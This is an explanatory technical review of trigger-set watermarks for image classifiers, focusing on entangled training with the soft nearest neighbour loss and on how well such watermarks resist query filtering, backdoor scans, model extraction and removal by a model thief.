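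Hitaj and Mancini used five well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as stand-ins for the stolen network. Their detector's accuracy ranged from 92.97% to 95.81%. This is mainly evidence that a pretrained network's features distinguish photographs from abstract art. A detector trained on abstract pictures could easily miss a small white square on an otherwise ordinary digit. Hitaj and Mancini suggest adding altered photographs to the training set to cover such cases. They also mention preliminary evidence that backdoor inputs produce different activation patterns, which they hoped to use in a later detector.

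Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, consider a thief who has real triggers. The thief trains a filter on equal numbers of triggers and normal queries to tell them apart, then places it in front of the network, hence the name "capsulation". A thief could plausibly obtain triggers because many watermarking schemes build them from the owner's identity with a published procedure, which anyone can run. The procedure is published so that a third party can check that the owner did not invent the triggers afterwards. A thief might also intercept the queries during an ownership test.

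To measure how well a watermark resists this, Li and colleagues propose the score

CAS = 2 × (1 − AUC of the best filter)

A watermark scores 0 for security if a filter can separate trigger queries from ordinary ones perfectly, and 1 if the filter does no better than guessing. Nobody can try every possible filter, so any measured score is an upper limit on the real security. The researchers tried four simple kinds of classifier on triggers made of random noise, pixels outside the normal range, visible stamps and slight alterations to the image. The score fell when the classifiers were more complex or had more examples of triggers. A watermark that looks safe against a thief with a few captured triggers may therefore fail against one who can generate thousands.

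### The cost of false alarms

An AUC does not depend on how common triggers are, and most of the experiments above used far more of them than a real service would receive. Suppose again that ten of every 10,000 queries are triggers. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results imply that Beatrix flagged about 4.8% of ordinary images. At that rate, it would catch nearly all ten triggers but also flag about 480 ordinary queries, so only about one alarm in fifty would be correct.

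A thief can tolerate that ratio if the total number of false alarms is low, because each one spoils only one answer. If the network is right 94% of the time, answering 4.8% of ordinary queries at random lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Doing so for 1% lowers it by about 0.8 points, which few customers would notice. A stricter cut-off normally lets more triggers through, but sometimes not many more. When Ma and colleagues used reflections in glass as triggers on traffic signs, Beatrix caught 99.99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% and 98.50% with a rate of 1%.

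The loss in accuracy can be smaller still, because the network often gets unusual inputs wrong anyway. In the MNIST experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the network misclassified 31.66% of the images that the monitor flagged at γ = 2. Answering the flagged images at random would have reduced overall accuracy by only about 0.35 percentage points.

The average false-alarm rate can hide differences between users, because the same ordinary users tend to get false alarms repeatedly. A customer whose scanner produces faint digits, or who writes in a style missing from the thief's sample, may see many random answers while everyone else sees none. The thief also estimates this rate from whatever ordinary data they have. If customers start sending a different kind of image, the rate will rise, because an anomaly detector cannot tell a new kind of customer from an owner's test.

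Hitaj and Mancini also describe an attack that avoids filtering. The thief steals several models for the same task from different owners, sends every query to all of them and returns the most common answer, breaking ties at random. On ordinary inputs the models mostly agree, so quality does not suffer and may improve. On one owner's trigger, only that owner's model has learned the intended answer, and the others give more or less random ones.

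A thief can avoid having to identify triggers by stealing at least three good models, running all of them on every query, and returning the answer that wins their vote. One test used seven digit-reading networks, each watermarked with its own ten abstract pictures as triggers. Alone, each network gave its owner's chosen answer on every trigger. When all seven voted, owners got that answer on about 25.5% of their triggers on average, and when three voted, on 34%. If the other two networks in the group of three had guessed digits independently at random, the figure would have been 43%. With only 30 triggers, the difference may be chance, but networks trained on the same digits may also tend to make the same guess about an unfamiliar picture, which helps them outvote the watermarked one.

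## How does entangled training work?

Most ways of recognising a trigger query depend on the network representing it differently from ordinary inputs. Entangled training rewards the network for representing stamped 1s and genuine 7s similarly.

Jia and colleagues designed the method mainly to help a watermark survive model extraction. Their toy network lost its watermark because ordinary queries revealed nothing about it. If the digit reader uses the same neurons for stamped 1s and 7s, a thief who copies how it handles ordinary 7s should also pick up some of the watermark. Similar representations might also hide the triggers from a detector, though the procedure doesn't optimise for that directly.

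### A measure of how mixed two groups are

To reward mixing, the owner has to measure it. Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL), which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, added a temperature setting and studied what happens when training pushes the loss up instead of down. For a batch of b points, the loss is

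SNNL = −(1/b) · Σᵢ ln [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is the representation of input i in some layer, and yᵢ is the input's group. Watermarking uses two groups, the triggers and the ordinary inputs of the target class. The term ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² is the squared distance between two representations, and T is the temperature.

Each exponential is a weight that equals 1 when two points coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The top sum adds the weights of the other points in i's group, and the bottom sum adds the weights of all the other points in the batch. If we pick a neighbour for point i at random, with probability proportional to its weight, the fraction is the probability that the neighbour comes from i's group. The negative logarithm of this probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The loss is the average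 of these negative logarithms over all the points.

For example, in a layer with a single neuron, every representation is a point on a line. If two triggers are at 0 and 1, two target-class inputs are at 5 and 6, and T is 1, then for the trigger at 1, the trigger at 0 has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The nearer target-class input is 4 units away and has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about 0.0000001. The fraction is almost exactly 1 for all four points, so the loss is nearly 0.

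Suppose the target-class inputs are also at 0 and 1. For the trigger at 0, the other trigger still contributes 0.37, but the target-class inputs at 0 and 1 now add 1 and 0.37. The fraction drops to 0.37/1.74, or about 0.212, and its negative logarithm is 1.55. The other three points give the same value, so the loss is 1.55.

The temperature controls how far the loss "sees". At a low temperature only the closest points carry any weight, while at a high one distant points count too. The same two arrangements can therefore produce very different numbers:

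| Temperature | Triggers at 0 and 1, target class at 5 and 6 | Both groups at 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.00000015 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

At T = 100, the loss is almost the same for the two arrangements. A high temperature still helps training pull together groups that start far apart. At T = 1, moving the separate groups slightly closer together barely changes the loss, so the gradient is almost zero. At T = 100, the same move raises the loss about 50,000 times as much.

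Frosst and colleagues define the loss as its lowest value over all temperatures, so that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of temperature. They approximate this value by starting from a preset T and adjusting it through gradient descent. In the example, the lowest value is 0 for the separate groups and 1.10 for the overlapping ones. Jia and colleagues also tune the temperature during training, with a separate one for each layer.

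The SNNL can be higher than it would be if the two groups were perfectly mixed. If all four points in the example sat on the same spot, the loss would be 1.10 at any temperature. The arrangement with one trigger and one target-class input at 0, and another such pair at 1, scores higher at T = 1 because each point's closest neighbour belongs to the other group. In a large batch with equal numbers of both groups, thorough mixing gives a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. A loss well above that means points tend to be closer to the other group than to their own. Training can raise the loss by pulling the two groups together or by pushing the members of each group apart. When Frosst and colleagues maximised the SNNL of random points in a plane, the points spread out across it.

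### From stamped digits to a watermarked network

The owner first chooses a source class and a target class, here 1 and 7, and a trigger such as the white square. The source images can also come from a different data set. The owner then decides where to put the square. The corner is one of 676 places where a 3 by 3 square fits into a 28 by 28 image.

Jia and colleagues use the network's gradients to choose where to place the trigger. They run source-class and target-class images through the network, compute the SNNL between the two groups, and calculate how much the loss would change if each pixel of a source image became slightly brighter. This gives a map of gradients the size of the image. A program slides the trigger across the map, multiplies each trigger pixel by the gradient beneath it and adds up the products. For a plain white square, this means adding up the nine gradients beneath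 it. The owner stamps the square where the total is largest, because it should do most there to bring the 1s closer to the 7s.

An optional step adjusts the stamped images themselves. To increase the overlap, the program can nudge every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, depending on which direction raises the SNNL:

x ← x + ε · sign(gradient of the SNNL with respect to x)

ε sets the size of the nudge. Attackers use the same calculation to make adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Such alterations sometimes work on other networks too. If an unrelated digit classifier also classified the adjusted images as 7, those images would be poor evidence of copying. An owner who takes this step therefore has more reason to test the triggers on independently trained networks.

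Training then alternates between two kinds of batch. Ordinary batches contain digits of all ten classes with their true labels, and the network learns from them in the usual way. After every few of these comes a mixed batch, which contains stamped 1s and genuine 7s, all labelled "7". The SNNL needs both groups, so it applies only to the mixed batches. There the training program minimises

L = L_CE − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

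L_CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the intended label, averaged over the batch. SNNLₗ is the soft nearest neighbour loss in layer l, measured between the triggers and the target-class inputs. The owner chooses κ (kappa), which sets how much mixing counts relative to correct answers. Setting κ to 0 produces an ordinary watermark.

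Because of the minus sign, a larger SNNL makes L smaller. Training always moves the parameters towards a smaller L, so it moves the two groups together. (The conclusion of Jia and colleagues' paper has this backwards, stating that minimising the SNNL increases entanglement. Their formula and experiments maximise it.)

In the one-neuron example, suppose κ is 0.1 and the temperature stays at 1. Going from separate groups to overlapping ones lowers L by 0.1 × 1.55, or 0.155, if the cross-entropy stays the same. If the overlap makes classification harder, it still lowers L as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.155. The cross-entropy would rise by that much if the network's probability for the intended label dropped from 90% to 77%. A larger κ therefore leads to more mixing but puts accuracy at greater risk.

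The sum covers several layers because similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in another. Stamped 1s could reach the same final representation as 7s through quite different neurons. A thief with the parameters can inspect any layer, so they could still see the difference in the earlier ones.

### Why the triggers join the 7s and not all the digits

Frosst and colleagues used the SNNL to mix ordinary classes with one another in the hidden layers. This mixing works against classification, because the network eventually has to tell the classes apart. They found that even in ordinary training, the last layer of a network's final block became steadily less mixed, while the layers below it became more mixed after an initial drop. A final layer needs well-separated classes to score them correctly.

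Stamped 1s and genuine 7s avoid this conflict because they are separate groups in the SNNL but share the label "7" in the cross-entropy. The network never has to separate them, so their representations can overlap all the way to the output. If the owner mixed the triggers with all ten classes, some stamped 1s would end up near 3s and others near 8s, and the final layer would have to separate them from those digits to classify them as 7s.

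Mixing with the target class also helps the watermark carry over to a stolen copy. A thief who extracts the model will query it with plenty of 7s and train the copy to recognise them, so features shared by 7s and stamped 1s are much more likely to reach the copy than features that only the white square activates.

The network's output still has to depend on the square, because plain 1s keep their true label. Somewhere in the network, adding the square to a 1 has to move its activations from the region of the 1s to that of the 7s. A neuron that responds to the square raises the loss if its activation separates stamped 1s from 7s. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 on stamped 1s and 0 on 7s adds 25 to every squared distance between the two groups. Training can reduce that activation while making neurons that normally respond to 7s respond to stamped 1s as well. But the early layers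 work almost directly with the pixels, so stamped 1s and 7s will always differ somewhat there.

### Did the groups actually mix?

In one of three checks, Jia and colleagues trained the 32-neuron digit reader again, this time with the SNNL term. The firing frequencies for triggers and ordinary digits became much more alike, so the network no longer had one group of neurons for the digits and another for the square. This is good evidence that the two tasks shared neurons, but weaker evidence that a single trigger looks ordinary, because firing frequencies leave out a lot of information.

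In a two-dimensional projection of the representations, triggers from an ordinary watermark formed their own cluster, while those from entangled training overlapped with the target class. However, two groups that overlap in the projection may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

For a numerical check, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA) and found that it rose as they increased κ. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this index for comparing representations between layers or between networks. Its simplest version is

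CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Before the calculation, each column's average is subtracted from its entries. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean greater similarity.

Subtracting the averages is harmless when comparing two networks, but it matters a great deal for watermarks. In the earlier example, the triggers are at 0 and 1 and the target-class inputs are at 5 and 6. Subtracting each group's average turns both groups into −0.5 and 0.5, so CKA is 1, the highest possible value, although the SNNL at T = 1 is almost 0. This result is trivial with only two points on a line, but for any number of points and neurons, shifting one whole group by a constant amount leaves CKA unchanged, even though a detector could spot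 the shift immediately.

CKA also requires corresponding rows of X and Y to describe the same input. Kornblith and colleagues define it for two sets of activations on the same examples, but stamped 1s and genuine 7s are different images with no natural pairing. The score can also change while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes work in which researchers achieved this by altering the representations of several layers to obtain CKA scores they had chosen in advance. The increase with κ therefore supports the claim that the two groups came to vary in similar ways, but it can't establish that they occupy the same region.

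A different measure gives a similar result. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the SNNL on its own watermark, which teaches the network to put a varied set of images from outside its task into one additional class. The paper measured the cosine similarity between representations of watermark inputs and ordinary ones, and took the lowest value across the layers as the overall score. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding the SNNL raised the score from 0.19 to 0.85. This measure also misses some differences, because it ignores length. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1 despite the distance between them.

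### What it costs the owner

Jia and colleagues compared entangled watermarks with ordinary ones across six combinations of data set and network, and found that entangled training lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. Much of this came from a single case, a residual network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), where accuracy fell from 91.64% to 88.33%. The drop in the other five averaged about 0.3 points. These figures don't include any accuracy lost to the ordinary watermark, so the total loss compared with a network that has no watermark could be higher.

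Two later papers repeated the method and included unmarked networks. For an ordinary watermark, *T2S* used stamped images, while Xiao and colleagues blended a pattern into the whole image.

| Experiment | Unmarked network | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *T2S*, CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 89.32% | 89.15% |
| *T2S*, CIFAR-100 | 70.28% | 70.31% | 70.12% |
| *T2S*, Tiny-ImageNet | 50.15% | 49.76% | 49.92% |
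| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.55% | 93.55% | 91.98% |

In the *T2S* experiments, entanglement itself barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the network lost 0.90 points in total, but an ordinary watermark alone lowered accuracy by 0.73, and the remaining 0.17 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Using the same dataset and architecture, ResNet-18, Xiao and colleagues found no loss from the ordinary watermark and a loss of 1.57 points from the entangled one. The two teams used different triggers and trained their networks differently, and either could explain the gap. Both teams' entangled networks learned the watermark, giving the owner's answer on 100% of the triggers in all three *T2S* experiments and on 99.88% in that of Xiao and colleagues. These figures don't subtract the rate at which unmarked networks give the same answer.

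The SNNL lowered accuracy more in Xiao and colleagues' own type of watermark, from 93.70% to 90.13%. They attribute this to the temperature, which training adjusts at the same time as the network's parameters, making it hard to balance mixing and accuracy. The two adjustments conflict in Frosst and colleagues' version, where the parameters change to raise the loss while the temperature changes to lower it. When two groups are still well apart, lowering the loss means lowering the temperature, which weakens the pull between them.

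Mixing doesn't have to reduce a classifier's accuracy. When Frosst and colleagues mixed the ordinary classes in the hidden layers, average accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the extra term prevents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data. A watermark, however, adds inputs with false labels. Pulling altered 1s into the region of the 7s may blur the boundary between the two digits, which would explain why the owner's model loses accuracy even though Frosst and colleagues' models gained some.

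Training also takes longer. Jia and colleagues say it requires 1.5 to 2 times as much training data. Adding one mixed batch for every two ordinary batches would give the lower figure, and adding one for every ordinary batch would give the higher. The SNNL also compares every pair of points in a batch. A batch of 128 has 8,128 pairs, and the program has to compute their distances separately in every layer that the loss covers.

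The method was harder to apply to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. That may be partly because the copy carries any difference between triggers and target-class inputs past the layers that could have removed it. Large hidden layers also made the calculation unstable in one residual network, so Frosst and colleagues had to replace ordinary distance with one based on cosine similarity.

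Tasks with many classes were also harder. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500, so the triggers have far fewer target-class images to mix with. The owner also has many more pairs of classes to choose from, and Jia and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to this choice. Similar classes, such as the digits 1 and 7, should be easier to mix because training doesn't have to move the triggers' representations as far, but they make weaker evidence of copying.

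The later experiments suggest how much the choice of triggers and classes might matter. On CIFAR-10, unmarked networks gave the owner's answer to the entangled watermark's triggers 0% of the time in *T2S*, but 17.53% of the time in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

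## Does entangled training hide triggers from a detector?

Entangled training did not hide triggers from a detector in Jia and colleagues' own test. They imagined a thief who extracts a model with an entangled watermark, offers it as an online service, and gives a random answer to every query that an anomaly detector flags. They tried two detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, on the activations of the last hidden layer, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

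| Detector | Triggers caught | Accuracy lost on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local Outlier Factor | 99.93% | 7.00 points |
| Isolation Forest | 92.82% | 8.64 points |

Even if the stolen copy had learned every trigger perfectly, the owner would get the chosen answer on only about 10.1% of triggers with Local Outlier Factor screening the inputs, and about 16.5% with Isolation Forest. Random answers would give 10%.

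Jia and colleagues nevertheless count anomaly detection among the attacks that their watermark withstands, because the filter makes the service much less accurate. A copy that classifies 90% of clothing correctly would drop to about 83%, so customers would see nearly twice as many mistakes. The lost accuracy is a reasonable objection to these two filters, but the triggers were still easy to separate from ordinary images.

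The triggers were also separable in the last hidden layer, where entanglement should hide them best. Jia and colleagues found the least separation between triggers and target-class inputs there, because the effect of the SNNL builds up from layer to layer. Triggers may be easier for a thief to detect in earlier layers. In residual networks, Jia and colleagues applied the SNNL only to the last three blocks, and they suggest that owners could restrict it to the last layers in general, since this slightly improves accuracy. Training would then put no pressure on the earlier layers to represent triggers and ordinary inputs alike.

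Three features of the test make it hard to say how much entanglement helped. One is that the thief had extracted the model. An extracted copy is trained on ordinary images with an ordinary loss, so nothing in its training pulls the triggers towards the target class. A direct copy of the owner's parameters might hide the triggers better.

Jia and colleagues also give no detection rates for an ordinary watermark, so entanglement may have made detection somewhat harder without preventing it. The triggers may also have been easy to spot because the images themselves were unusual. In other Fashion-MNIST experiments, they made their triggers from handwritten digits. If they did so here, the detectors only had to tell digits from clothes. Extracted copies give the owner's answer on only some of the triggers, yet Local Outlier Factor flagged almost all the triggers. This suggests that it was detecting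 unusual images, whether or not the copy had learned the watermark.

### Would a better-tuned detector cost less?

The extracted Fashion-MNIST models correctly classified 88% to 90% of ordinary images, so the accuracy losses imply that Local Outlier Factor flagged about 9% of them and Isolation Forest about 11%. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 1% would reduce the thief's accuracy by about 0.8 points.

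Yang and colleagues ran the same two detectors at much lower rates, flagging between 0.20% and 0.83% of ordinary images on their watermarked models for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Filtering reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.44 points on the two CIFAR data sets, so these detectors need not reduce accuracy by seven points. They caught at most 37.12% of the triggers, but those triggers came from Yang and colleagues' own watermark, which uses collages of four ordinary images. The results therefore don't show how many entangled triggers the detectors would catch at these lower rates.

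Jia and colleagues report only one setting for each detector, so estimating the effect of a stricter cut-off requires an assumption, here that the anomaly scores of triggers and ordinary images follow bell curves with the same spread. If Local Outlier Factor flags 9% of ordinary images and 99.93% of triggers, their average scores are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary images would still catch nearly 99% of triggers. For Isolation Forest, the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, and the same limit on flagged ordinary images would lower its detection rate to about 64%. Real scores may have a long tail of high values among ordinary images, and then a stricter cut-off would miss more triggers than these estimates suggest.

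Jia and colleagues suggest that the detectors flagged so many ordinary images because of the "curse of dimensionality". The last hidden layer of their convolutional network has 128 neurons, and even a large sample leaves most of a 128-dimensional space empty, which makes many ordinary images look isolated. A thief could reduce this problem by compressing the activations before looking for anomalies, as Chen and colleagues did before clustering.

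The thief could also lose less accuracy to false alarms by passing flagged queries to a small classifier of their own instead of answering them at random. Most ordinary images would then still get the right answer. The thief would need some labelled images to train this classifier, and would have to avoid using the stolen model's answers as labels, because those could carry the watermark over. All this suggests that the seven-point loss is specific to one setting and that a thief could reduce it.

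### Comparing the image with the answer

The SNNL term changes how the network represents an image, but the thief also has the image itself. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the image is enough to recognise triggers. They applied eleven watermarking schemes to five data sets, producing 55 marked models. Their thief has the stolen model's parameters and half of the test images.

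For each class, Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary 7s should redraw 7s well and other images badly. When a query arrives, the thief gives the image to the autoencoder for the class the stolen model predicts. The thief then measures the difference between the original and the redrawn image in three ways, and treats the query as a trigger if any of the three exceeds its limit. Lee and colleagues set the limits to flag at most 0.1% of the images used to train the autoencoders.

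A stamped 1 should do badly on this test. The marked model classifies it as a 7, so the autoencoder for 7s has to reconstruct a 1. Even if the network represents the stamped 1 exactly as it represents a genuine 7, the picture still shows a 1. The owner can't solve this by choosing a trigger that makes the 1 look like a 7, because unrelated models would then classify it as a 7 too.

Lee and colleagues measured detection accuracy on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector reached at least 85% on 38 of the 55 models. The table gives its accuracy for entangled watermarks. Because the two groups were equal in size, the accuracy sets limits on how many triggers the detector caught and how many ordinary images it flagged, and the last two columns are calculated from those limits.

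| Data set | Detection accuracy | Triggers caught, at least | Ordinary images flagged, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.55% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 92.19% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.47% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 84.49% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.76% | 75.5% | 24.5% |

On MNIST, the thief could catch nearly every trigger and lose at most about 2.6 points of accuracy. The loss is much less certain for the other data sets. The 0.1% limit applied to images that the autoencoders were trained on, and new images are harder to redraw. On TinyImageNet, each autoencoder had only about 25 training images. For one of the other watermarks on that data set, detection accuracy was 39.40%, which is so far below chance that the detector must have flagged at least 21% of ordinary images. Jia and colleagues' objection about lost accuracy may therefore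 be right for tasks with many classes and little data.

The apparent success of entanglement on CIFAR-10 has simpler explanations. The marked model gave the owner's answer on only 15.54% of the triggers, even without subtracting the rate for unmarked models, and Lee and colleagues consider 15.54% too low to support a claim of ownership. The other triggers therefore went to the autoencoder for a different class, perhaps their true one, which could redraw them better. The autoencoders also missed triggers that had no entanglement. When the triggers were images unrelated to the task, the CIFAR-10 model learned all of them, but detection accuracy was still only 49.73%.

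On the other four data sets, entangled triggers were about as easy to detect as an ordinary watermark, photographs stamped with text, which had detection scores between 79.60% and 98.31%. The scores for the two watermarks never differed by more than six points, and the entangled triggers were easier to detect on MNIST and TinyImageNet. Lee and colleagues used different network architectures for the two watermarks, so small gaps are weak evidence that either one is easier to detect.

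Lee and colleagues judged only one scheme robust against this detector. Its triggers are ordinary images with false labels, and detection accuracy ranged from 55.50% to 85.50%. They attribute the scheme's success to its images coming from the same source as the rest of the training data. The detector may still have caught some triggers because the images did not match their labels.

This comparison of picture and answer may also explain why the autoencoders did so well on images, whereas Jia and colleagues' detectors did worse on images than on hidden layers. An image of a 1 is not unusual among ordinary digits, and a small white square changes few of its pixels, but the image becomes suspicious when the network classifies it as a 7.

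### Why a high SNNL does not make triggers indistinguishable

No detector can do better than guessing if triggers and ordinary inputs follow the same distribution in everything the thief examines. A high SNNL does not guarantee that the distributions match, even within a single layer.

Two large groups of equal size from the same distribution have an SNNL of about ln 2, or 0.69. Entangled training rewards every increase beyond that value too.

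Triggers can have a high soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL) and still be easy to detect, as an example with invented activations shows. Ordinary inputs from the target class lie at the even numbers along a line and triggers at the odd numbers, with many of each, so every point's nearest neighbours belong to the other group. At a temperature of 1, the SNNL is about 3.05, more than four times the value for two identical distributions. Yet a thief who notices that ordinary inputs always fall on even numbers can recognise every trigger.

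Changing the temperature does not help. As the temperature rises, the loss for a long row of points falls towards ln 2, the value for perfect mixing, while the groups remain just as easy to tell apart. This arrangement would therefore count as almost perfectly mixed under Frosst and colleagues' version, which takes the lowest loss over all temperatures.

Frosst and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained a network to generate handwritten digits. They rewarded it for raising the SNNL between its images and real MNIST digits, compared pixel by pixel. The generated digits were realistic and varied, but noticeably smoother than those from a standard image generator. Frosst and colleagues suggest this may be because the loss is highest when a generated image lies between two real ones. An image can therefore score well by being close to several real digits without matching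 the fine detail of any of them.

A small difference that occurs every time can also have almost no effect on the SNNL. Suppose triggers and target-class inputs are perfectly mixed except for one neuron, which outputs 0.1 on every trigger and 0 on every ordinary input. This adds only 0.01 to the squared distance between any trigger and any target-class input. At a temperature of 1, the SNNL falls from 0.693 to 0.688. If κ is 0.1, removing the difference would lower the training loss by 0.0005.

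But the neuron fires on every trigger and never on an ordinary input, so a detector based on firing frequencies could easily find it. Local Outlier Factor would probably miss it, because the distances hardly change. A thief has good reason to run several detectors, so the owner's triggers have to evade all of them.

Another experiment by Frosst and colleagues suggests that a higher SNNL can even make unusual inputs stand out more. They trained two networks on photographs of house numbers and showed both networks CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The ordinary network placed many of these photographs among the house numbers and classified them confidently. The other, trained to mix its ordinary classes, put them in a separate cluster. They also found that outliers in such networks had unusually few neighbours from the predicted class, so a thief could check each query's neighbours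 for this sign.

That finding may not carry over to watermarks. Jia and colleagues mix the triggers with a single class instead of mixing the ordinary classes with one another, and they train on the triggers, whereas Frosst and colleagues did not train on the outliers. If the method works as intended, a stamped 1 should have many 7s near it. Frosst and colleagues' experiment is mainly a reason not to treat the SNNL as a general way to make unusual inputs look ordinary.

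### Finding a marked model

Entangled training did better against Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that looks for a backdoor in the model itself and doesn't need anyone to send a trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest alteration that makes the model classify images from the other classes as that class. In a clean model, these alterations should be roughly similar in size. A backdoor makes its target class easier to reach, so that class may need a much smaller alteration.

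The method measures this difference with an anomaly index, which is the distance between an alteration's size and the median, relative to the usual spread. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. The alteration is also a guess at the trigger, which a thief could use to filter queries or retrain the model.

On Fashion-MNIST, Jia and colleagues found that models with an ordinary watermark had an average Neural Cleanse anomaly index of 8.84. Models with entangled watermarks averaged 1.24 over five runs, so Neural Cleanse did not detect the watermarks.

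Jia and colleagues give two reasons. Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor works on images from every class, but their watermark uses only one source class. Neural Cleanse also looks for small alterations, but an owner's trigger can be large or even come from another data set. If both watermarks used the same triggers, these reasons would apply equally to both, so they couldn't explain the gap between the two indices.

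The distance between the classes is a better explanation. Jia and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer in two dimensions for a watermark with bags as the source class and T-shirts as the target class. The ordinary watermark had moved these two classes closer together, which makes it easier to turn one into the other. The entangled watermark left the distance between them almost unchanged.

Jia and colleagues also tried to recover the trigger by altering a blank image until an extracted model assigned it to the target class. The resulting images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real triggers. Random noise could reach about 0.4, so the search gave no useful information about the trigger.

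These results protect an owner against a thief who needs to know what the trigger looks like, but offer little protection against the anomaly detectors and autoencoders, which compare each query with ordinary inputs and work without knowing the trigger. The thief in Jia and colleagues' threat model already knows that the model has a watermark, so the thief would learn nothing from a scan that only confirms this.

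Passing one scan also doesn't mean that a model would pass others. Neural Cleanse can flag the wrong class. *MEA-Defender* (2024) proposes a watermark that combines two ordinary images, and reports a test of Neural Cleanse on extracted CIFAR-10 models. The watermark's target class was "bird", but Neural Cleanse flagged "deer" and "dog", with anomaly indices of 2.896 and 2.208.

Other scans rely on clues that Neural Cleanse does not use. *ArmSSL* (2026) tested one called DECREE on encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other tasks. DECREE searches for an alteration that makes the representations of many images alike. It identified two earlier watermarks with 99% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.23% of clean encoders. Those watermarks were vulnerable because their triggers had very similar representations.

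## Does an entangled watermark survive copying and removal?

Entangled watermarks survive model extraction far better than ordinary ones, and pruning barely weakens them. But a thief who knows how owners build such watermarks can still remove them. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues almost completely erased one while lowering the model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

### Why a copy might inherit the watermark

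Suppose the digit reader computes its score for "7" from two neurons. Neuron A responds to the shape of a 7, and neuron B responds to the white square:

score = 4A + 4B

With an ordinary watermark, a genuine 7 gives A = 1 and B = 0, a stamped 1 gives A = 0 and B = 1, and both score 4. The thief's queries never contain the square, so B is always 0 and the thief can't learn B's weight from the answers. If that weight stays near 0 in the copy, a stamped 1 scores about 0 and the watermark is lost.

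After entangled training, a stamped 1 might give A = 0.8 and B = 0.2, which still scores 4. A thief who learns A's weight from ordinary 7s now gets a copy that scores the stamped 1 at 3.2, so copying the ordinary task also copies most of the watermark.

The example assumes that the copy also has a neuron A. In a real extraction, the thief trains a new network from random starting values and sees only the original's answers. The new network could learn to recognise 7s without using neurons that also respond to stamped 1s. Jia and colleagues expect it to rebuild the shared features anyway, which is plausible but needs testing.

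### What remained after extraction

In their test, the thief has the watermarked model label the owner's training images, then uses them to train a copy with the owner's architecture and the standard loss. The table gives watermark success rates minus the rate for unmarked models.

| Task | Ordinary watermark, owner's model | Ordinary watermark, copy | Entangled watermark, owner's model | Entangled watermark, copy |
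| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% |
| Spoken words | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, residual network | 75.60% | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.90% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37% | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% |

On average, copies gave the owner's answer on 38.39% of entangled triggers and 5.77% of ordinary ones. The first four rows are the best evidence that entanglement helps, because there the owner's model had learned both kinds of watermark well. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the owner's model had barely learned the ordinary watermark, so the watermark's low rate in the copies is weak evidence about whether it survives extraction.

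The results also varied widely between runs. For spoken words, the rate was 41.65% plus or minus 22.39 points, so some owners would do much worse than average. But even a low rate can be enough to claim ownership of a copy. Jia and colleagues calculate that at 18.74%, an owner needs just under 100 queries to do so with 95% confidence, if unmarked models match no more often than chance.

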